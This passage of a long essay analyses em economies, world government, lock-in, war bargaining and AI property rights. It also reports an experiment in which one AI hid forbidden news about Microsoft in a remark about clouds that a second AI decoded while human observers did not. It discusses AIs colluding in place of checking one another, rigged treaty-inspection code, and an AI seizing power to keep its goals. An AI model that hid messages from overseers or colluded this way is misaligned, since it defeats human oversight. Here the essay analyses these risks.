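Caplan's objection about pain is more serious. Hanson thinks employers would seldom torture ems, because employers in advanced industries today hardly ever use pain to motivate workers. Caplan answers that today's workers would quit if their employers tried it. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution motivated them well enough. Hanson's prediction therefore seems to require that ems can leave bad employers, so somebody must enforce their right to leave.

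Hanson also disagrees with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander about what makes a life valuable. Alexander couldn't see what hard-working ems would use their consciousness for. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson accuses him of seeing value only in leisure, sex and wandering thoughts, which he finds odd because Alexander is one of the most productive people he knows.

Hanson counts ems as humanity's descendants. According to another Econlib post (2016), when Caplan asked him to rate several outcomes, Hanson gave a 5 to reaching the em stage and a 4.9 to reaching it and having biological humans die out a year later. Caplan thinks such an extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened. Someone who agrees with Caplan will want protection for humans no matter how happy the ems are.

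### Whether selection would leave such lives alone

Even if the first ems had good lives, competition might prevent their successors from living well. Alexander's earlier essay *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) defended something like Bostrom's "all work and no fun" scenario, with more confidence than Bostrom had. Alexander was pretty sure that once minds could edit themselves and one another, fierce competition would eliminate love, family, art and hobbies.

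If ems earn 10% more than subsistence, as Hanson guesses, they can spend only about an eleventh of their income on anything other than staying alive. A lineage with no wish for music or retirement could do the same work for 9% less, and would get the contracts if it charged that price.

Caplan reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any editing. Employers would copy only a tiny fraction of people, so he asks why they wouldn't pick the most robot-like ones, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He finds this reassuring in one respect, since docile ems wouldn't threaten anybody. But it also means that most of Hanson's detail about em society may be wrong, because Hanson derives it from the behaviour of ordinary humans.

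A reader of Caplan's post went further and suggested that engineers would keep the intellect and remove self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part of the brain that one could remove without breaking the rest. The reader conceded this but thought that anyone able to emulate a whole brain would by then understand it far better. Both points seem right, but at different times. Hanson's defence fits the first ems well, because they would be close copies of people. But ems would run so fast that, as Caplan notes, they would live through millennia in one human year, which leaves selection and engineering plenty of time to change them.

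### Three things that could stop a race nobody wants

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. By this definition, an evolutionary future could be good or bad. His historical example is farming, which produced more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. No one decided that humanity should farm, but over thousands of years people who lived by hunting and gathering had to move away, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers.

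Assadi argues that three conditions could each prevent a future of this kind. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Independent powers could coordinate strongly enough to ban them jointly. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it pleased. Writing $G$, $C$ and $D$ for these conditions and $E$ for an evolutionary future, he gets

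$$P(E)\ \ge\ P(\text{no }G)\cdot P(\text{no }C\mid\text{no }G)\cdot P(\text{no }D\mid\text{no }G,\text{ no }C).$$

If each factor is 0.5, multiplying them gives a probability of at least 12.5% for an evolutionary future. The probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and do nothing about competition.

Assadi uses the numbers to show how confident somebody must be to dismiss the danger, and doesn't recommend any in particular. To get the product down to 1% with equal factors, one would have to be about 78% sure of each condition in turn. The bound assumes that competition is certain to win when all three conditions are missing, so a person who gives that only an 80% chance should lower 12.5% to 10%. Assadi would also reduce the figure to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, or loses control to AIs, before competition can win.

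The factors are conditional, which is easy to forget when filling in numbers. Distrust that keeps states from forming a world government would probably obstruct treaties too, so if a world government fails to form, treaties are more likely to fail as well. But the absence of a world government is also some evidence that defence is easy, since easy defence would prevent anyone from conquering the world.

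A detailed and well-enforced universal treaty could itself count as a singleton, as Bostrom's moral code does. Assadi acknowledges that the border between coordination and world government is fuzzy. He can't tell whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, its loose first constitution (1781–1789). So the disagreement between people who want a singleton and people who want strong coordination is partly about words, and the rest is about whether anybody needs a monopoly of force.

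### Fishing without a policeman

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people often manage a shared resource without a singleton. Assadi uses her example of Alanya, a Turkish fishing community that worked out a system in the 1970s to limit the number of licences and divide the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats didn't interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved one place along every day, so everybody fished everywhere over the year. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

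The rotation gives nobody the best fishing spot for long, so nobody has much reason to overturn the system. A fisher whose turn has come will also notice at once if another boat is in his place. States have managed something similar on a larger scale, as when they agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Copyable minds would be harder to manage in this way. Illegal copies would be harder to detect than fishing boats, since they may be running on a computer in a basement. Cheating could also do more damage, because a lineage that cheats may double every month and soon outnumber those who kept the agreement, whereas a fisher who cheats only catches some extra fish. Nearly everyone would therefore have to comply with limits on copying, and violations would have to be caught early.

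A strong defensive advantage can protect people without any agreement. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live by hunting and gathering because farmers could not reach their islands until people learned to navigate oceans. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them, which would protect their inhabitants just as well. Today, North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul.

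A community this well defended could fall behind and stay safe. But the same advantage would also protect a neighbour that tortured its ems. It wouldn't protect territory that nobody yet held, which would still go to whoever expanded fastest. Assadi doesn't claim to know whether technology will end up favouring defence.

### Why sensible bargainers still fail

If everyone would gain by restraining competition, it is puzzling that rational agents wouldn't agree to do so. Assadi's answer draws on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of war. War is destructive, so two states that could foresee its outcome would both do better by dividing the stakes accordingly instead of fighting.

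Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. The stronger state would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The stronger state expects 0.5 from war and should accept any larger share. Its rival expects 0.3 and should concede anything up to 0.7. Every division that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

Private information can make this range vanish. If the stronger state has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 0.8, it won't take less than 0.7. If the rival doesn't know about the weapon and puts that chance at 0.5, it won't concede more than 0.6. The stronger state could tell the rival about the weapon, but the rival has reason to suspect a bluff, and a full demonstration might show the rival how to counter it. In Assadi's example, the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear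 forces could survive a first strike, because the proof could make them easier to destroy. A leader's resolve is even harder to demonstrate.

The bargain can fail even when both sides know everything, if the stronger state cannot commit to keeping it. Suppose the rival hands over 0.6 of the territory. That gain would raise the stronger state's probability of winning a later war to 0.8, which would let it demand up to 0.9. The rival would then be left with 0.1, when it could have expected 0.3 from fighting at the start. Unless the stronger state can bind itself to stop at 0.6, its rival may prefer to fight immediately.

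Assadi also considers whether wealth would make bargaining easier. Rich people gain little from each extra dollar and have more to lose. Suppose somebody values wealth by its logarithm and counts bare subsistence as no better than death. She can rob an equally rich neighbour, which will double her wealth if she succeeds and get her killed if she fails. If she lives on 100 times subsistence, the robbery is worth trying only if the chance of success is at least 87%. At 1.1 times subsistence, Hanson's guess for ems, a 12% chance is enough. Wealth would therefore do least to promote peace after the Malthusian collapse, and agents who wanted to rely on it would have to make their agreements while still rich.

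### Promises that machines could keep

Better technology might remove much of the difficulty. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so states might someday prove the strength of a weapon while keeping its design secret. Reliable lie detectors would let leaders demonstrate resolve. To make commitments credible, Assadi mentions a proposal that countries signing an environmental treaty deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they break it. This could work for other treaties too, if none of the parties can seize the money from whoever holds it.

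Two more ambitious ideas involve AI. Advanced AIs might modify themselves so that they could not break a promise, then show one another their code as proof. Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement by themselves. Either approach could let powers that distrust each other limit copying everywhere without putting anyone in charge. Anyone confident of this might reasonably stop worrying about an evolutionary future.

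Assadi isn't confident. If advanced AIs resemble today's machine-learning systems, their code may be about as informative to them as a brain scan is to a human, though they might redesign themselves to be easier to read, since that would make them better partners. They would also need a way to know that the code on display is the code that will run.

He takes a warning about jointly built machines from the Underhanded C Contest, which invites programmers to write code that looks harmless to expert readers but isn't. In 2015, the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, on an imaginary treaty between two nuclear states. An inspection device would measure an object, compare it with a real warhead and report only whether they matched, so that neither side learned the other's designs. Entrants had to write software that passed its tests but later reported a match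 for fakes, which would let a cheating state get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed during a real inspection, which let a very small amount of fissile material pass as a warhead.

One can read too much into this. Another researcher told Assadi that the trick might have failed in a language that allows mathematical proof of what a program does, although people can still misunderstand what they have proved. AI inspectors may also be better than human judges at finding such tricks, but AI cheats would presumably be better at devising them, and nobody knows which side would gain more.

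Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* proposes relying on many AIs that hold one another in check, much as the United States Constitution limits the power of each office and sets the offices against each other. A small player among many has an interest in upholding rules that let it trade with the rest. This is plausible while every player stays small, but the worry is that one could grow large by copying itself. The same essay describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which one AI, forbidden to pass on bad news about Microsoft, hid it in a remark about clouds on the horizon, which a second AI understood but human observers did not. AIs that can communicate this way might collude instead of checking one another.

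### Competing first and enjoying later

In Bostrom's argument, agents who value a good life lose ground because they spend resources on living it while others reinvest, but they could postpone that spending. Carl Shulman, writing on Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), imagined two civilisations that set out to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, while the Locusts only want to expand. He argued that the Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast as the Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then start making people happy.

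Any probe must carry an enormous library of engineering and navigation data, and an instruction to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to that data. Most of the probe's mass is not data, so Shulman guessed that the instruction would slow the journey by about a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, much less than the differences that luck would cause.

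In an endless universe, even this tiny handicap would eventually ruin the Eudaimonians, because the faster probes would get ahead and enclose them. But distant galaxies are receding, and only those within some billions of light-years are reachable, so the race will end. As the end nears, hurrying wins less and less territory, and the Eudaimonians would stop burning stars for speed. Error-correcting codes would keep their goals from mutating on the way, which removes the variation that selection needs in Hanson's model of the same race. If they ended up with half of everything, the result would be half as good as having it all.

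A commenter on the post accepted the logic but noted that following it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it. Another commenter worried that the Eudaimonians might have to spend all their resources defending territory against the Locusts, leaving none for the happy people.

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, generalised the idea. Anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has cause to survive and gather resources now. Selection therefore favours patient agents, whether or not they are selfish. In the earlier example, the eudaemonic agents owned 0.6% of all wealth after 1,000 years because they had spent a third of their income on music, friends and philosophy. If they had saved that money instead, they would still own 99% and could turn to those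 pursuits when growth ended, though they would have gone without them for a thousand years.

Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has not worked like this so far. Animals, including humans, mostly don't plan backwards from distant goals, so those that simply enjoy spreading have done better than those that would have to work out why they should. Parents also can't copy their values into their children. A charitable foundation has the same problem because the staff it hires slowly pull it back towards the values of the general population. An AI that could specify its successor's goals exactly would have neither problem.

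Christiano expected humanity's long-term values to be mostly altruistic. He thought a future built on them might be ten times worse than one built on his own values, but probably not a thousand times. He admitted that values might change for the worse during the transition to machine intelligence, but put the chance that people would handle this at between 50% and 90%. A commenter objected that the kind of AI humans know how to build with stable goals may be too inefficient to survive competition, even if it could survive as a singleton. If so, patience works only for agents who solve the difficult engineering problem of making such AI competitive before their less careful rivals get ahead.

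Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, agrees that far-sighted altruists might not die out but expects them to remain a minority. Companies, governments and rich individuals also plan strategically, and he doesn't see how caring about the next million years would help anyone displace them. A selfish person who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as any altruist. Tomasik generally distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change, and his default guess is that the mix of selfish and altruistic power will resemble that of today's elites. He also expects values to drift for reasons unrelated to selection.

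Fanatics can be patient too. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models the spread of values with the replicator equation,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f),$$

where $x_i$ is a group's share of the population, $f_i$ the rate at which its values spread, and $\bar f$ the average rate. A group's share grows while its values spread faster than average. In one run, people who share Christiano's values start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. Christiano's allies rise to just over 20% and then decline towards nothing as the fanatics take over.

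Crawford chose these numbers for illustration. He doubts that any fanatical group would stay ahead for ever, and thinks it equally implausible that the altruists would. Patience protects values from impatient competitors, which weakens Bostrom's case that only a singleton could save them. But patience doesn't help good values against bad ones held by equally patient people.

### What a bad singleton would cost

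An attempt to create a singleton could be disastrous even before the singleton took power. The Foresight Institute points out that several countries could start a nuclear war. If one of them believed that a rival would soon have an AI able to take over the world, it would have a reason to attack first, even if the belief were false. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton could sometimes be dangerous too.

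He also expects some singletons to waste much on extra layers of bureaucracy. Whether this waste outweighs the gains would depend on how the singleton governed and on the severity of the problems that only it could solve. Assadi mentions Hanson's related worry that a world government with no competitors might slowly rot, as old firms, legal systems and software seem to do.

Bostrom's main fear is that the singleton turns out bad, because a whole civilisation then goes bad with it. Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. The expected share of people under tyranny is 10% with either a singleton or ten equal and independent governments. But the chance that everyone lives under tyranny is one in ten with a singleton and one in ten billion with the ten governments. Any good governments that remain also provide rivals, refuges and examples, which would not exist under a world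 tyranny.

This comparison is slightly too favourable to the multipolar world, because its governments wouldn't fail independently. If Bostrom is right about competition, all ten face the same pressure and might be ruined in the same way. Dividing power among them protects against one ruler's mistakes, but much less against a change that makes each government stronger.

Assadi quotes another essay by Caplan, *The Totalitarian Threat*, on how long a world tyranny might last. A dictatorship with foreign rivals has to keep up with them, so it must allow some change and guess which changes are safe. A global dictatorship could stagnate because it would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan thinks this would make it more stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

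## Whether a singleton could keep its own rules for very long periods

Caplan had tyrannies in mind, but a benign singleton would need to be just as durable, because a limit on copying works only while somebody enforces it. If enforcement lapsed, minds that doubled every month would need more atoms than the observable universe contains within twenty years. They would therefore be back at subsistence before then, even if the limit had held for 100,000 years.

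### What a million years requires

Suppose the singleton has the same chance, $h$, of collapsing in every year. Its chance of lasting $t$ years is then $(1-h)^t$, or very nearly $e^{-ht}$. For even odds of lasting a million years,

$$h=\frac{\ln 2}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 6.9\times 10^{-7},$$

which is about 7 in 10 million. For 90% odds it must be about 1 in 10 million. A state with an even chance of surviving the next century runs a yearly risk of about 0.7%. That is ten thousand times too high, and the state's chance of lasting a million years is $2^{-10{,}000}$.

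Natural disasters alone could stop a singleton from keeping its rules for a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending human civilisation for good. This works out at 1 in a million a year, which would leave a 37% chance of lasting a million years even if nothing else went wrong. Machines should face less risk, partly because pandemics don't infect computers. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mainly because their dust blocks sunlight for some years, and a civilisation with nuclear power or enough stored energy could wait that out.

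The risk may also fall over time. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a government that can secure itself for only ten years, but uses that time to find a way of securing the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage carries a 4% chance of collapse, the government has about a 50% chance of surviving the 17 stages needed to pass a million years ($0.96^{17} \approx 0.50$). The table compares this with a constant risk, counting survival to the end of the stage in which each date falls.

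| Years | Constant risk of 7 in 10 million a year | 4% risk in each doubling stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 44% |
| 1 trillion | practically zero | 22% |

If risk falls over time, the annual risk in the first decade can be nearly 6,000 times what the constant rate allows. But the seventeenth stage lasts about 655,000 years, and its total risk must be no higher than that of the first decade. No government has come close to such a record, so the argument that a singleton could do so depends on what new technology would make possible.

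Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the odds that an institution will last. Someone might think there is a 20% chance that a well-designed institution would be practically permanent, and an 80% chance that it would run a 1 in 1,000 risk of ending each year. She should then give it about a 20% chance of lasting a million years, though she thinks it will probably be gone within a few thousand. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they are especially confident about millions of years on Earth. These claims are about what people could build, not whether they will build it.

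Physics imposes some risks that no singleton could eliminate. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats*, a 2018 post on the blog Technically Exists, points out that no agency could prevent the heat death of the universe, or a spontaneous decay of the vacuum spreading at the speed of light. Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own existence, so nothing meets his definition if it is taken literally. The definition still works for threats that some agency could avert, and these are the threats that matter to a population policy.

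### An agency, its rules and their purpose

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson complained that MacAskill used the term "value lock-in" for different things. It helps to specify what has to last. For example, a singleton might cap the population at a trillion minds so that every mind can live comfortably. The singleton, the cap or the comfort could disappear while the other two remained.

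Rules can outlive the agency that made them. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified and restructured, and more than a thousand years later, after his empire had fallen, Napoleon adapted the result and spread it across Europe. An agency can also repeal its own rules while remaining in power. And a rule can stay in force after it has stopped serving its purpose. For example, if the population cap counts only whole minds, owners may fill the world with modules that are not legally minds, and everybody will be poor again even though the cap is still in force.

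MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any regime, and he includes values that specify how they should be revised. Similarly, the purpose of controlling population, keeping everyone comfortable, matters more than which regime does it. A successor that achieved this by some other rule would do just as well, so the collapse of the first singleton need not be a disaster. But even a singleton that lasted for ever might fail to keep everyone comfortable.

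### How an AI could preserve its founders' instructions

Holden Karnofsky argued that this century could lock in the shape of society for billions of years. He later named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, and called his own treatment of it hand-wavy. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a much fuller argument. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

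To keep its rules, a singleton must first preserve information about what its founders wanted. A written text preserves too little of what people meant. For example, nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma raised by a new technology. But an institution could store a whole mind that understood its founders' aims and consult it on hard cases. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution.

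Digital error correction can protect such a mind from accidental damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the value that most of them share. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With eleven copies it is wrong about 4 times in 10 billion. The chance of error falls exponentially as copies are added, so protecting the data for even billions of years takes only moderately more hardware. Keeping the copies far apart guards against earthquakes and fires.

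An AI also need not age or die, which removes the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. The evidence on how much death matters is mixed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. They also cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be right if death does little to shorten a regime but considerably changes its ideology.

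An institution that already dominates the world's armies and economy would still have rivals, but it could staff every essential service with loyal AIs so that nobody could bring it down by going on strike. In principle, it could also assign one AI to watch each human. At the 2022 prices quoted in *AGI and Lock-in*, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people continuously would have cost some $700 trillion a year, several times world output. If the price fell sixfold each decade, which is the slow end of the historical range, the annual cost would be about $3 trillion after thirty years.

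Digital minds would be harder to watch because there could be so many of them. If each needed a watcher of its own size, half of all computing would be used for surveillance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less would probably be enough, since the institution mainly has to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a comparable power or escaping into space. That level of surveillance may keep the institution in power, but a population cap needs more, because a hidden lineage can break the cap without threatening anyone's rule. MacAskill suggests that a regime able to design its subjects could make them endorse it, and would then not need to spy on them. If a singleton controlled the design of every mind, it could similarly design them not to want to copy themselves beyond their quota.

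To lock in rules of their choosing, people would need to know how to give an AI a chosen goal, which they cannot yet do reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. They argue that AIs of human ability would be enough, and that a dominant institution could ban competing AIs that were cheaper but less trustworthy. If the problem went unsolved and an AI seized power, it could presumably use many of the same methods to preserve its own goals, whether or not these included any human interests.

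### Selection among the singleton's own parts

Bostrom recognised that even without outside rivals, a singleton must run its internal affairs so that no development at home overturns its constitution. He thought this would probably mean controlling the fitness function of its own agents. Those agents include its officials. Suppose one kind of inspection office starts with a millionth of the enforcement budget and is slightly better than the others at winning money, so that its budget grows 0.01% a year faster than theirs. It will have half the total after about 138,000 years ($\ln 10^6/0.0001$), without anyone needing to plot a takeover. Seven such takeovers could happen one after another in a million years.

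Error correction would deal with random copying mistakes, but identical AIs would still diverge after a century of doing different jobs. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes frequent resets to a state that the institution has thoroughly tested. If the singleton restored the original offices and budget shares every thousand years, the ambitious office would grow by only about a tenth, relative to the others, before its share returned to a millionth. This should work as long as the offices cannot influence the resets. If they can lobby over the date of the next reset, or over which state counts as the original, selection will favour offices that are good at lobbying.

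MacAskill expects stability to increase as society approaches technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered nearly everything it could discover, because no invention will then upset the existing order. Assadi points out that maturity could also reduce stability. Technology has recently changed too fast for selection to spread the institutions best suited to any one stage of it, but once technology stops changing, even a very weak selection pressure can have its full effect. A singleton at technological maturity would thus face fewer sudden shocks but would have to watch much more carefully for slow trends.

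### When obeying a rule means reinterpreting it

An AI that enforces a rule has to keep learning about the world, and learning may change its goals. Error correction ensures that the AI's program runs correctly, so it can't prevent changes that result from the program running correctly on new experience. If the AI's goals are stored in a separate file, the institution can preserve that file. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's values may be too.

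Even if a singleton preserved its goals perfectly, the things they refer to may change. The cap of a trillion minds, for example, depends on what counts as a mind. Ten thousand years later, the population might consist of modules that combine for an afternoon's work and then separate, and someone would have to decide how many minds they make. A lenient count would effectively remove the cap without a formal repeal.

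Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose waking the original AI judge, which has had no chance to drift, and explaining the case to it. The explanation might be slanted, so the institution should wake several copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and have them compare conclusions. Copies that know less could question those that know more, and reject any ruling that broke a principle they had never wanted broken. The institution could also test its AIs in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. These measures seem a good defence against gradual drift and careless officials. They are weaker against a false belief about the world that everyone now shares, because all the briefings would contain it.

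If the judges still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose a safe, second-best answer and forbid further study of the question. At the extreme, it could stop philosophy, then technology, and finally all social change. A frozen society might well last a million years on Earth, but it could not correct a mistake made at its founding. Bostrom thought that a singleton could permit novelty and experiment, since it would keep the power to step in if something became harmful. This approach is more attractive, though it relies on the singleton noticing the danger in time and still considering it a danger.

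The resets could also be morally wrong, because repeatedly erasing what AIs have learned might harm them, if AIs can be harmed. A singleton founded to give digital minds good lives could then end up mistreating its own officials. *AGI and Lock-in* raises this problem but does not try to solve it, beyond suggesting that someone might design minds that resets would not hurt.

### A flaw in every copy

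The calculation for three or eleven copies assumed independent errors, but every copy would share a design flaw. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each century that somebody finds a way to disable every copy at once, the odds of lasting a million years are about 1 in 22,000, however many copies there are. Resetting the AIs doesn't help either, because it restores the flaw too.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, since a hack that would do limited damage in a divided world might do worldwide damage in a centralised one. The natural remedy is to use several different designs, so that no single attack works on all of them. But minds built differently may also understand the founding rules differently, so protecting against a common flaw may weaken agreement about the institution's purpose. More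 hopefully, each flaw needs repairing only once. If the institution survives its early failures and the supply of undiscovered flaws runs down, its yearly risk should fall, much as in MacAskill's stages. To make these repairs, though, it would have to be willing to change its founding design, which the rest of the scheme tries to prevent.

### Decay without competitors

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson worries that a world government might decay with age, as large software systems do. As programmers add features and adapt a system to new machines, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another, and every further change takes more work. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but the owners nearly always end up throwing the system away and writing a new one. Hanson sees something similar in legal systems, in firms (which grow more slowly as they get older, though they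 don't seem to die at a higher rate) and in empires. But biospheres and competitive industries keep renewing themselves, and he asks which kind of system a world government would be.

These examples don't show that every world government must fall. A decrepit firm fails because its customers can buy from someone else, but a decrepit singleton has no competitor to lose its subjects to, so it could stay in power for a very long time while doing its job badly. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a dialogue about this question, one speaker argues that a well-constructed world government could survive without competition, just as single cells survived before any of them banded together. The other replies, fairly, that people want more from a government than survival. For example, if an agency's inspectors became too muddled to find illegal copies, its population policy would fail, but the agency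 itself could last another hundred thousand years.

A singleton could slow this kind of decay by preserving the original version of its AI administration and returning to it, whereas a human government cannot recall its first civil servants. It could also keep its basic rules few, simple and independent of one another, though Hanson himself asks whether that would be enough. But the world would have changed since the restored administration was designed, and patching it to fit would start the decay again. Writing a new administration from scratch would avoid the accumulated patches, but would give whoever wrote it a chance to change its purpose.

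In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson extends the worry from institutions to culture. He suggests that weak government may be a big reason why past societies competed so much, and that this competition weeded out customs that worked badly. Competent government would let such customs last longer. He expects some places to pursue useful goals and others harmful ones, which should help adaptation in the long run because the better places would win out. Under a singleton there might be only one such place, though it could preserve some variety by letting regions govern themselves and compete under fixed rules about copying and violence. It would then have to stop the most successful region from growing into a challenger. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that he came to worry more about a competent world government with bad values than about a rotten one.

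### Colonies too far away to police

The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so a colony on the far side might wait 200,000 years for an answer from the capital. Soldiers sent to put down a rebellion there would take even longer to respond, and they might lose. MacAskill suggests that star systems could be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely. He presents this as a source of stability, but it would also protect a colony that rebelled. A singleton that could not retake its colonies would have to make sure beforehand that none of them wanted to leave.

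Bostrom proposed that a singleton could preserve its rules through its colonists' motives. Every probe the singleton sent out would have a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require the probe to give the same desire to anything it built. Another would raise the standard of verification as technology improved, so that each generation checked its successors more thoroughly than its makers had checked it, and the chance of defection approached zero.

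Even if each probe's risk of defecting falls towards zero, the total number of defections can grow without limit, because the number of probes also grows. At a fixed risk of one in a billion, settling 100 billion stars would produce about 100 rebel colonies. If settlement spreads outwards at a steady speed, the number of new colonies each year grows in proportion to $t^2$, where $t$ is the time since settlement began. If each one's chance of defecting fell in proportion to $1/t^2$, the same number would defect every year indefinitely. The total stays finite only if the chance falls faster than $1/t^3$.

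Repeated inspections reduce the risk quickly if they are independent. If each inspection misses one bad probe in a hundred, five inspections together miss one in 10 billion. The risk has to fall a thousandfold between year 1,000 and year 10,000, which takes only two more inspections. The main difficulty is again a shared flaw, since five inspectors of the same design may all miss the same thing.

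Colonies would also learn different things and might come to interpret the law differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that every colony carry the same procedure for settling disagreements when colonies meet. Colonies that followed it could keep the rules and their purpose in force over distances too great for any single agency to exercise command. Bostrom counts even a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton, so this arrangement could still qualify under his definition.

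A singleton has no rivals, so it need not hurry. Bostrom thought it could delay distant settlement until it had the technology to keep its colonies loyal. Until then, it would have to stop anyone else from leaving, because one unauthorised ship could found a civilisation that put no limit on copying.

### Meeting another civilisation

Waiting would be more dangerous if another civilisation was already expanding. *AGI and Lock-in* names alien civilisations as the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable order, because they might be stronger at first contact. MacAskill thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if life on Earth died out. Aliens are more of a threat to plans for billions of years than to plans for one million. If an alien civilisation had been expanding for as long as humanity's descendants, but twice as fast, it would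 control eight times the volume.

The singleton might protect itself by settling quickly and leaving enjoyment until later, as Shulman's Eudaimonians did, or by relying on its stars being easy to defend. It might also make a treaty. MacAskill describes how two powers could have AIs enforce an agreement, if each could verify that the other's military machines were built to obey it. Machines built by aliens who had developed separately for billions of years would be harder to verify than a rival country's, though both sides might have much better tools by then.

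Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. A singleton that had limited copying for a hundred million years would then be one local power among several, like Bostrom's careful country with a faster-growing neighbour. It might survive by lifting the limit to raise an army.

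## The case that AIs would respect human property because they need secure property themselves

A single dominant AI able to protect human property would be equally able to take it. Some writers think human property would be safer in a world of many powerful AIs, even with no single enforcer. Each AI would own property too, and might be unable to keep its own property rights secure while violating everyone else's.

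### Choosing robots as one chooses a country

Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) gives an early version of the argument. When Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future, most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts he met at a workshop would accept powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what matters most.

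Hanson asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want people they liked, demand for their skills, cheap goods and protection from robbery and violence. They wouldn't look for a place full of sickly, stupid people, or study how its inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Retirees would care less about demand for their skills, but just as much about protection. Hanson compares the period when robots are not vastly more capable than humans to choosing a country to work in, and the later period to choosing one to retire in. By then humans would have little to sell, but income from their property could still buy them a comfortable life on the edge of a very rich economy.

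This works only if the robots use the same law with humans as they use among themselves. Hanson recommends aiming for such a law, but he doesn't explain why robots would keep applying it to people who had nothing to offer them. One commenter asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law wouldn't give them other good values too. If engineers have to build in that obedience, Hanson's plan requires much the same skill as the plan he criticises. His plan would be easier only if robots had their own reasons to uphold the law.

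### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026) argues that AIs might leave human property alone even if taking it would be easy. Suppose many AIs own property, and a coalition of them takes everything that humans own. Every AI would then have seen owners lose everything because others were stronger, and would have reason to fear the same could happen to it. Because of this fear, AIs would work and invest less. There would then be less to buy, so even an AI whose property nobody touched would be worse off.

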